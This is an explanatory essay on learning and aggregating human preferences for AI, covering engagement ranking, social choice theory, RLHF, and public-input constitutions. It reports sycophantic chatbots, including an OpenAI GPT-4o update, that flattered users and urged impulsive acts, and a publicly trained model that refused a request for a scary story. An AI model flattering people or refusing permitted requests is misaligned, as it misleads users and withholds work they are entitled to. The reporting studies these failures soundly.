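Social media companies have long used people's behavior to infer what they want. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, share the post or spend at least two minutes on it. This method treats engagement as a revealed preference.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, to see what the ranking added to the user's own choice of whom to follow. Participants then saw both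 sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings are spread. Conventionally, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. Participants liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. But they liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 SD, and those engagement-ranked political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

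Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement. Judged by time on the site, then, people prefer a ranking that selects political tweets they say they would rather not see. A man who replies to an angry tweet may enjoy arguing, or the tweet may have provoked him into a reply he would rather not have written. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we cannot tell which from his behaviour alone. What he says he wants is further evidence, although he may say he dislikes political rows because it sounds better.

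Measuring how people feel would not have settled the matter either. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement-ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry. The tweets did make people slightly happier (by 0.12 SD), but also angrier (by 0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. Anyone ranking tweets by how good they make people feel has to decide how much extra happiness makes up for the extra anger.

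The researchers also tried ranking the tweets by what people said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more like it. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly 20 each person had rated, breaking ties at random. The resulting selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

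However, most of this improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new selection contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents as before. Someone may sincerely want to read insults about people who vote differently. A feed that gave him these would serve his stated wishes, but the people insulted might reasonably object.

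When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the selection contained much less of it and no more tweets from people's own side. This worked because many tweets had equal scores, so the researchers could add another aim without overriding anyone's stated preference.

The researchers never ran these selections as live feeds, and they could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, around half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from political opponents that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The experiment shows that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, particularly about politics, but it does not show what would happen if a platform followed stated wishes for a year.

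### The chatbot that agreed with everyone

Chatbot developers often ask users directly whether they like an answer, but approval can mislead developers too. Relying on it can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts justify. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

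OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

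*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither this statement nor the later one gives figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed or how many users disliked the new model.

Other evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond one update. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters and reward models sometimes preferred well-written agreement to a correct answer that contradicted the user. The paper also points out that sycophancy can look like respect for different values, because a model may agree with a conservative in one conversation and a liberal in the next, even though each hears only their own opinion.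 A woman who wants a second opinion on whether to lend her brother money, for example, would only hear her own view repeated.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different version of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth used no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

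People who used the sycophantic version felt better and more understood after their conversations than those who used the neutral version, and rated the conversations as more helpful. But their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no better. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with them, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

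Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic AI changed what people compared their friends with. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to lower satisfaction. The researchers could not randomly assign the size of the gap, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction.

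That difference is small (0.20 SD) and comes from a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance. It is also not obviously a harm, since someone may become less satisfied with her job after hearing about a better one and still be glad she heard. But the sycophantic AI seemed understanding partly because it was instructed to agree, whereas a good friend would sometimes have told her to get some sleep.

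In another of the studies, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

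These choices differ from what people said in advance. The researchers asked 228 other people what kinds of support mattered to them. Respondents valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 SD), but valued information about equally from both. Perhaps people do not know how much they will enjoy an AI's sympathy until they receive it, or perhaps they enjoy it but would still rather get it from a friend.

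The experiment also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. People with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as friends and family. A company that measured user satisfaction after three weeks might therefore still train its models to flatter people.

### Replacing the user's approval

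Developers have begun to measure sycophancy in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people had asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when the user had argued with Claude, compared with 9 per cent when the user had not.

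To train its models to be less sycophantic, Anthropic had Claude write pairs of answers to invented relationship problems, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The company then tested its newer models on real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. On relationship problems, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude did most of the grading, which limits the evidence. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

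This method replaces the user's approval with the company's own standard of good advice. Users may be better off, particularly if they have told Claude only their side of an argument. But Anthropic is then deciding what a good adviser would say as well as asking what users want, and that decision requires a view about what is good for them.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would instead judge AI systems by their effects on people's lives. They propose measuring several kinds of well-being, including physical, emotional, financial and relational, with safeguards so that a large gain in one cannot hide a serious loss in another. A chatbot that cheered people up but weakened their friendships would then score badly. The proposal is untested, and they warn that it is not ready to serve as a reward function.

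### One desire or several?

A monist could say that stated wishes, clicks and later judgements are all imperfect measures of one underlying desire. Random errors would not explain why engagement favours angry political tweets, or why approval favours agreement, but the monist can reply that some of the measures are biased.

We can check a thermometer against a better instrument, but it is less clear what we could check a measure of desires against. Later judgement seems a natural candidate, because people have had time to see the consequences, but it does not always lead to the same conclusion. User feedback helped to persuade OpenAI to withdraw its sycophantic model within days, whereas the participants in the three-week experiment grew more attached to theirs. Using an AI can also change the person who later judges it.

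The evidence fits better with the view that people want several things and that each measure captures some of them better than others. None of these studies compared the stated wishes, clicks and later judgements of the same people, so this remains an inference. It explains how a man could be right about what he wants and still ask for accurate answers, reply to angry tweets and prefer a chatbot that makes him feel understood. If he shows the chatbot a short story he has written, it may not be able to give him both honest criticism and the praise he was hoping for.

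## Rules for combining many people's preferences

If millions of writers show the chatbot their stories, the company behind it has to choose how it responds by default, and the writers will not all want the same mixture of praise and criticism. This conflict would remain even if they all ultimately wanted only happiness. People who want happiness still compete for the means to it, like two families bidding for the same house. They also find it in different things, so one man may need his drum kit while his neighbour needs silence. Immanuel Kant illustrated the point with King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. Francis reportedly said that he wanted exactly what his "brother Charles" wanted.

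Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, philosophy and mathematics, studies aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one decision or ranking.

### One set of ratings and three winners

Suppose the company is considering three defaults. Under option X the chatbot mostly praises a story, under Y it mostly criticises, and under Z it does some of each. The chatbot's users fall into three groups, who rate each option from 0 to 10.

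| | X (praise) | Y (criticism) | Z (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (40%) | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Group B (35%) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Group C (25%) | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so it picks X, which 40 per cent of users like best.

If we weight the ratings by the size of each group and add them up, Y wins. Its total is 0.4 × 4 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.6, compared with 5.0 for Z and 4.0 for X.

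Three other rules pick Z. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first-place ranking and one point for each second-place ranking. For every 100 users, Z gets 125 points, Y gets 95 and X gets 80. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time, and Z beats X by 60 to 40 and Y by 65 to 35. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest. The lowest ratings are 0 for X, 2 for Y and 5 for Z.

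All these rules treat every user alike and start from the same ratings, but they use different parts of those ratings. Plurality counts only first choices, so it picks the option that 60 per cent of users like least. The sum favours Y because group B likes criticism so much. Borda and pairwise majority use the order of each user's preferences but not their strength, and Z does well because nobody ranks it last. Maximin depends only on the least satisfied group, however small, so ten people could block an option that millions loved.

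### Comparing one person's points with another's

If group C's ratings were doubled from 0, 2 and 5 to 0, 4 and 10, its ranking would stay the same and its members would accept the same gambles, as with Leila's three scales for her Saturday evening. But the total for Y would rise to 6.1 and the total for Z to 6.25, so Z would now have the highest total.

The members of group C may care twice as much as the first set of numbers suggested, or they may just write bigger numbers. We can't tell which from their choices, because they would make the same choices in both cases. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

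One response is to rescale each person's ratings so that her favourite option gets a 1 and her least favourite a 0. The totals are then 0.40 for X, 0.45 for Y and 0.49 for Z, and doubling C's ratings no longer changes them. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so someone choosing between two fonts would count as much as someone choosing between two cancer treatments.

Amartya Sen suggested that rough comparisons might be enough. People make them all the time, as when a nurse treats a crushed hand before a sprained thumb without measuring suffering in units. In the example, Y has a higher total than Z as long as one of C's original points is worth less than 1.8 of anyone else's, so the company only needs to judge whether the true exchange rate is above or below 1.8. It can reject X without judging what C's points are worth, because X would not win at any positive exchange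 rate.

### Arrow's theorem

The doubling made no difference to plurality, Borda or pairwise majority, because these rules use only the order in which people rank the options. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule of this kind always gives a reasonable group ranking. His conditions, in their usual modern form, are as follows.

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
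- It gives the group a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people.

Pairwise majority fails the second condition. Suppose group A ranked Y second instead of Z, perhaps because they find a mixture insincere, and group C ranked X second instead of Y. Then 65 per cent of users would prefer X to Y, 75 per cent would prefer Y to Z, and 60 per cent would prefer Z to X. Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

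Researchers disagree more about how often cycles happen than about whether they can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as more people compare answers. Such results depend on assumptions about how preferences vary. If everyone ranks three options at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9 per cent as the group grows, and if everyone agrees, there is no cycle.

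Borda fails the fourth condition. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although most of the group like blue best. If the three blue supporters moved green from last place to second, red would drop to 4 points and blue would win with 6, even though nobody had changed their mind about red and blue.

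Several standard ways around the theorem each give up one of its assumptions. One is to assume that preferences follow a pattern that prevents cycles. In the original ratings, the options lie on a line from praise, to both praise and criticism, to criticism, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the person in the middle of the line then wins every majority vote. Here that person belongs to group C and favours Z. This approach does not cover the many disagreements that do not fit on one line.

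A company can also choose only a winner instead of producing a full ranking, accept that a third option will sometimes affect the result, or use ratings as well as rankings. The weighted sum gets around Arrow's theorem by using ratings, but it requires comparisons between people, which Arrow had hoped to avoid. The theorem shows that designers have to give something up, not that all rules are equally bad.

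### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, another economist, John Harsanyi, proved a theorem that seems to support adding up people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which applies the theorem to RLHF, explains its main conditions. Both the individuals' and the group's preferences between lotteries must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. If the group must also treat its members symmetrically, the weights are equal.

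A small example shows what the theorem rules out. A mother and her son can spend Saturday on a compromise that gives each of them a utility of 5, or they can toss a coin and let the winner plan the day, which gives the winner 10 and the loser 0. Both are indifferent, because the coin toss is also worth 5 to each of them on average. A family that used maximin, which judges an outcome by its worst-off member, would score the compromise 5 and either result of the toss 0, so it would prefer the compromise even though neither member does. A family that added the two utilities would get 10 in every case and be indifferent, as the third condition requires.

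Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group should sometimes break Harsanyi's axioms. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. If giving it to either patient would be equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than choosing one of them. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that fair treatment is part of the outcome, so getting nothing after a coin toss differs from getting nothing because the doctor prefers the other patient. This reply works only if designers know in advance what people consider fair.

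The theorem also does not settle the dispute over C's ratings. The numbers 0, 2 and 5 represent C's preferences exactly as well as 0, 4 and 10 do, but "equal weights" picks Y with one set and Z with the other. If the company accepts Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem gives it a reason to add people's ratings, but does not determine which units to use.

### How RLHF settles disagreements

Developers who train a single reward model on many people's comparisons are also combining preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that a person will prefer an answer to another one. In the chatbot example, Z would win 62.5 per cent of comparisons, Y 47.5 per cent and X 40 per cent. The reward model would therefore give Z the highest score, though nobody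 at the company had decided that a compromise should outweigh group B's enthusiasm.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, seemingly minor choices can change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace a split vote on a pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, which changes the winner in the colour example from red to blue.

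Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students on low incomes. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the poorest 20 per cent of users and −1 point to each of the others, whose time it wastes. On average users gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points from it, but answers that include it lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

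Borda ranks answers by average utility if the disagreement resembles random noise that affects every answer in the same way. It can get this order wrong when a minority cares intensely about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the right order from comparisons alone. They add that giving extreme preferences more weight is not always an improvement, since letting the people with the strongest feelings decide could be dangerous.

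They also tested the effect on real data, in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for the one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1 per cent for the one trained on both.

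Their remedy was a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates disagreement. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer only 13.4 per cent of the time, and was about two percentage points worse than the standard model at recognising helpful answers. This method suits questions where a bad answer could do serious harm, but on matters of taste it would favour answers that offend nobody.

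### Lies, copies and unanimous votes

Borda also gives people a reason to lie. The three blue supporters could falsely rank green second, and blue would win. Someone paid to compare chatbot answers could similarly rank a strong rival to her favourite below an answer she likes less.

Some rules remove this temptation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example. This rule picks one person at random and adopts her stated favourite. Nobody can gain by misstating her favourite, because it matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she named. But the chatbot's users would average 4.8 points under this rule, less than they would get from Y or Z.

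Another weakness is that near-copies of an option can distort the scores. If the colour example included two almost identical greens, red's lead over blue would grow from one point to three, although nobody's favourite is green. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It requires a measure of how close two answers are, and choosing that measure is a matter of judgement.

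Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. Their result applies to models that score answers by adding up features, such as length and politeness, with the same weights for every answer. Training picks the weights that best fit all the comparisons overall. If those weights strongly reward length, a long answer can outscore a short one that everyone preferred.

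### How much users can lose on average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much utility can be lost when a method uses people's comparisons but has no data on how much they care. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

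One analysis assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model. A number β sets how reliably she picks the answer she likes better. At β = 4.6, if one answer has utility 0 and the other has utility 1, she picks the one she likes less 1 per cent of the time.

Suppose that 19 per cent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and all other answers 0, while the remaining 81 per cent give it 0 and all the others 0.1. When users compare the special answer with another, the minority almost always choose it, and the majority choose it about 39 per cent of the time because their preference is weak. Every pair of answers therefore splits the users about 50–50, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have about 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, it is impossible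 to tell from the data which answer is special.

For this reason, every method that uses one comparison per person has a distortion of at least (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) in some cases with many possible answers. With β at 4.6, that is about 2.34. RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher, but at most the square of this bound, about 5.5, if there is no limit on how far training can move the model.

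Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do far worse under the usual penalty for drifting. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the model almost never gives. The scores of two other answers then depend mainly on how often people prefer each to the popular one. An answer that a tiny minority loves may win slightly more often against it than one that most people mildly like. If the penalty keeps the model from switching to the popular answer, the model must choose between the other two, and it picks the one that hardly anybody wants. The possible loss grows exponentially with β.

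A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. It studies a version that limits how extreme the scores can be, and traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tended to give before training. Without that mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers could therefore reduce the loss by having people compare answers from the model they are about to train. Both papers assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and neither measures how much real users lose.

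### Asking more, or mixing the answers

A 50–50 split can mean that nobody minds which answer they get or that two camps strongly prefer different answers. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of user and how common each is. How long people take to choose may also show how much they care.

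With this information, developers could pursue something other than the highest average. For example, one answer might give everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the rest 1. Both average 2, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids single scores. It trains a model against rivals, and the model wins whenever people would prefer its answer. Training continues until no rival could be expected to win more than half the time. In the original example, the trained model would always give Z. In the version with the cycle, it would praise half of the stories, criticise a fifth and do both for the remaining three tenths, a mixture that no fixed style would beat on average.

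Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the penalty for drifting. But users may not like a chatbot whose manner depends on chance. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers the whole population and not any particular group within it. A group can therefore do badly even when the average is good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says such alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit, and notes that some of this work has appeared only as preprints.

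### Coherent extrapolated volition

People might disagree less if they were better informed. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they were better informed, thought more quickly, were "more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together (quoted in Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). The AI would predict these wishes and act on those that agree.

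This could settle some disputes. Suppose group A would learn from experience that praise had not improved their writing, and would change their ratings to 4 for praise, 8 for criticism and 7 for both. Plurality, the weighted sum, Borda and pairwise majority would then all pick Y. Only maximin would still pick Z, because group C still dislikes criticism.

The main objection is that better-informed people may still disagree, as the farmer and the bride do about the weather. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act only where the improved wishes cohere, and that stopping it should take less agreement than making it act. That would prevent it from imposing one group's wishes on everyone else. This approach is less helpful when the AI has to do something. A chatbot has to respond to the story somehow, and if the improved wishes of groups B and C conflict, the company still needs a rule. Users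 would also have no obvious way to check a claim about what wiser versions of themselves would want.

### Agreement on principles

Gabriel thinks designers should look for fair principles rather than the true theory of value. Even if someone discovered the true theory, he argues, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who disagreed with it. He draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles free and equal people could accept despite their different beliefs.

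One possibility is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A Christian may oppose torture because she believes human life is sacred, and a utilitarian because torture causes suffering. Gabriel suggests that human rights might have this kind of support across cultures, so an AI that respected them would not be imposing one group's morality on another.

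Rawls also imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. If the chatbot's users had to choose without knowing which group they belonged to, a cautious user would pick Z, which guarantees her 5 points. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for the highest average, and a user who followed him would pick Y, with an expected 5.6. The veil makes the choice impartial, but people behind it still need a view about risk and a way to compare the groups' ratings.

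Critics object that principles broad enough for everyone to accept are too vague to guide anyone. Gabriel discusses a 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were poorly represented.

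A defender of shared principles can reply that they need not settle everything. A ban on helping people commit violence, for example, can apply to everybody while another procedure, such as a vote, settles the balance of praise and criticism. Someone must still interpret the principles in hard cases. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions keep negotiating whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people affected can challenge the result.

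### Bargaining

The groups could also negotiate. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option with the highest product of their gains, where a gain is how much better off someone is than she would be without an agreement. Suppose that a rating of 0 represents having no chatbot. The geometric mean of all users' ratings, which ranks the options in the same order as the product, is then 5.0 for Z, about 4.6 for Y and 0 for X.

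Doubling C's ratings raises the scores of Y and Z by the same proportion, to about 5.5 and 5.9, so Z still wins. This kind of bargaining therefore works without a way to convert one person's points into another's. It also gives everyone some protection, because an option scores 0 if even one person gains nothing from it.

The result depends heavily on what people would have without an agreement. If group A could get a rival company's chatbot that they rated at 6, they would refuse both Y and Z. To keep group A in the agreement, the others would have to offer something like a lottery between X and Z with more than a one-in-five chance of X. A group can therefore do better because it is rich or powerful and has an alternative, even if its claim is no stronger than anyone else's.

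One reply is to replace people's actual alternatives to a deal with a fair starting point, such as equal shares of the company's effort, and then apply Nash's rule. A group's power outside the negotiation would no longer affect the result. But people have to agree on the starting point before they can bargain, and a group that benefits from its power has little reason to give up that advantage.

### Personal settings within shared limits

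The company could avoid much of the argument by letting each user choose. Group A would get praise, B would get criticism and C would get both. The average would be 8.75 points, compared with 5.6 for the best single default. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* notes that chatbots with user accounts can already adapt to custom instructions and remembered conversations.

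Researchers on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI that serves people with different values, have proposed other ways to avoid a single answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a distinction by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues between three kinds of pluralism. A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views in one answer. If asked whether a couple should marry before having children, it would explain several positions. A steerable model adopts the perspective that a user asks for, so it would answer as a Catholic or a secular adviser on request. A model with distributional pluralism gives different answers about as often as people in a population would, so its answer would vary from one conversation to the next.

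Separate settings work less well when people care about one another's choices. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's 1970 theorem to RLHF. The theorem shows that no rule can work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous preferences and give each of at least two people the final say over some private matter of their own.

To see why, suppose there is one chatbot that flatters its users, and either Victor, Paul or nobody can have it. Victor disapproves of such chatbots. He would most like nobody to have it, but would rather have it himself than let the gullible Paul use it. Paul enjoys such chatbots. He would most like Victor to have it, because he thinks a little praise would do Victor good, but would rather have it himself than let it go unused. If Victor decides whether he has it, nobody having it ranks above Victor having it. If Paul decides whether he has it, Paul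 having it ranks above nobody having it. But both men prefer Victor having it to Paul having it, so the three rankings form a circle.

A liberal can reply that Victor's opinion about Paul's chatbot should not count. If the rule considers only what each man wants for himself, Paul gets a chatbot that flatters him and Victor does not. Most people already treat a neighbour's taste in books this way. The reply is less convincing when one user's setting harms someone else. A man who turns on a setting for aggressive letters may send them to his former wife, who would be objecting to the harm done to her, not just to his taste.

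Settings also help only if a model follows them consistently. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas, such as whether an AI monitoring a factory should intervene in a chemical leak before it has permission. They reworded each dilemma in five ways without changing any relevant fact. The wording alone changed how often a model took a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. A user who had chosen a cautious setting could not rely on a model whose caution depended this much on wording.

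The company needs one policy on the threatening letter, however many settings it offers, because the sender and the recipient cannot both get what they want. People may agree more easily on a few limits like this than on the right amount of praise. Someone still has to set these limits, and the people who will live with them have reason to want a say.

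## Trials of using public input to guide AI

Researchers have tried to give the public a say in how AI behaves by asking people to vote on rules for a chatbot, interviewing them about the values behind their opinions, and helping small groups write joint statements on political questions. If people who disagreed at first later agree, they may have wanted some of the same things all along. But they may agree because the wording is vague, the organisers recruited agreeable people, or the people running the discussion steered them.

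### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, some deliberately controversial. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not meet, such as for the AI to report crimes, which left 275 statements.

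Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. If 90 per cent of each group agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95 per cent of the larger group but only 60 per cent of the smaller one agreed, it scored 0.57, although about 83 per cent of all voters supported it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first of these two statements would have been kept.

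*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because a statement with a large majority could still fail. But the scoring protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to form one of the groups. A strong objection held by only one voter in 50 hardly affects the score.

Most statements did not divide people much, even before the researchers selected the most popular ones. The votes on the median statement were about as one-sided as an 88 to 12 split with nobody abstaining. Neither the statement that an AI should put the common good above individual rights nor the statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare won over both groups. Both rank one value above another, while the statements that passed mostly name a single good quality, such as honesty or respect, without specifying what should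 give way to it. The votes are therefore better evidence that people share a list of values than that they agree on how to weigh those values against each other.

Participants also voted without discussing the statements or giving reasons, so the trial measured how much they already agreed but did not test whether discussion would lead them to agree.

### Two lists of principles, two models

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles, which they called the Public constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in the Standard constitution, the list Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid. Anthropic's list drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights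 and included principles missing from the public's list, such as one against appearing to have medical expertise.

The researchers used each list to train a model with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model rather than a person picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and developers use these choices for further training. The two models' training differed only in the list used. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

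Some of the models' answers differed more noticeably. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view on such controversial claims. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model refused. The public's list includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." People who voted for this principle may not have been thinking of users who ask for a scary story.

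On political questions, the Public model's answers resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the Standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want an AI to follow rules they have chosen without wanting it to share their opinions.

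The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow specific principles in their constitutions. The differences between the models fit the differences between their constitutions, but this is weaker evidence than a test of each principle would be.

### Looking for the value behind a slogan

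People can vote for the same statement for different reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find those reasons by interviewing people for *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a study supported by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and each picked one of three requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

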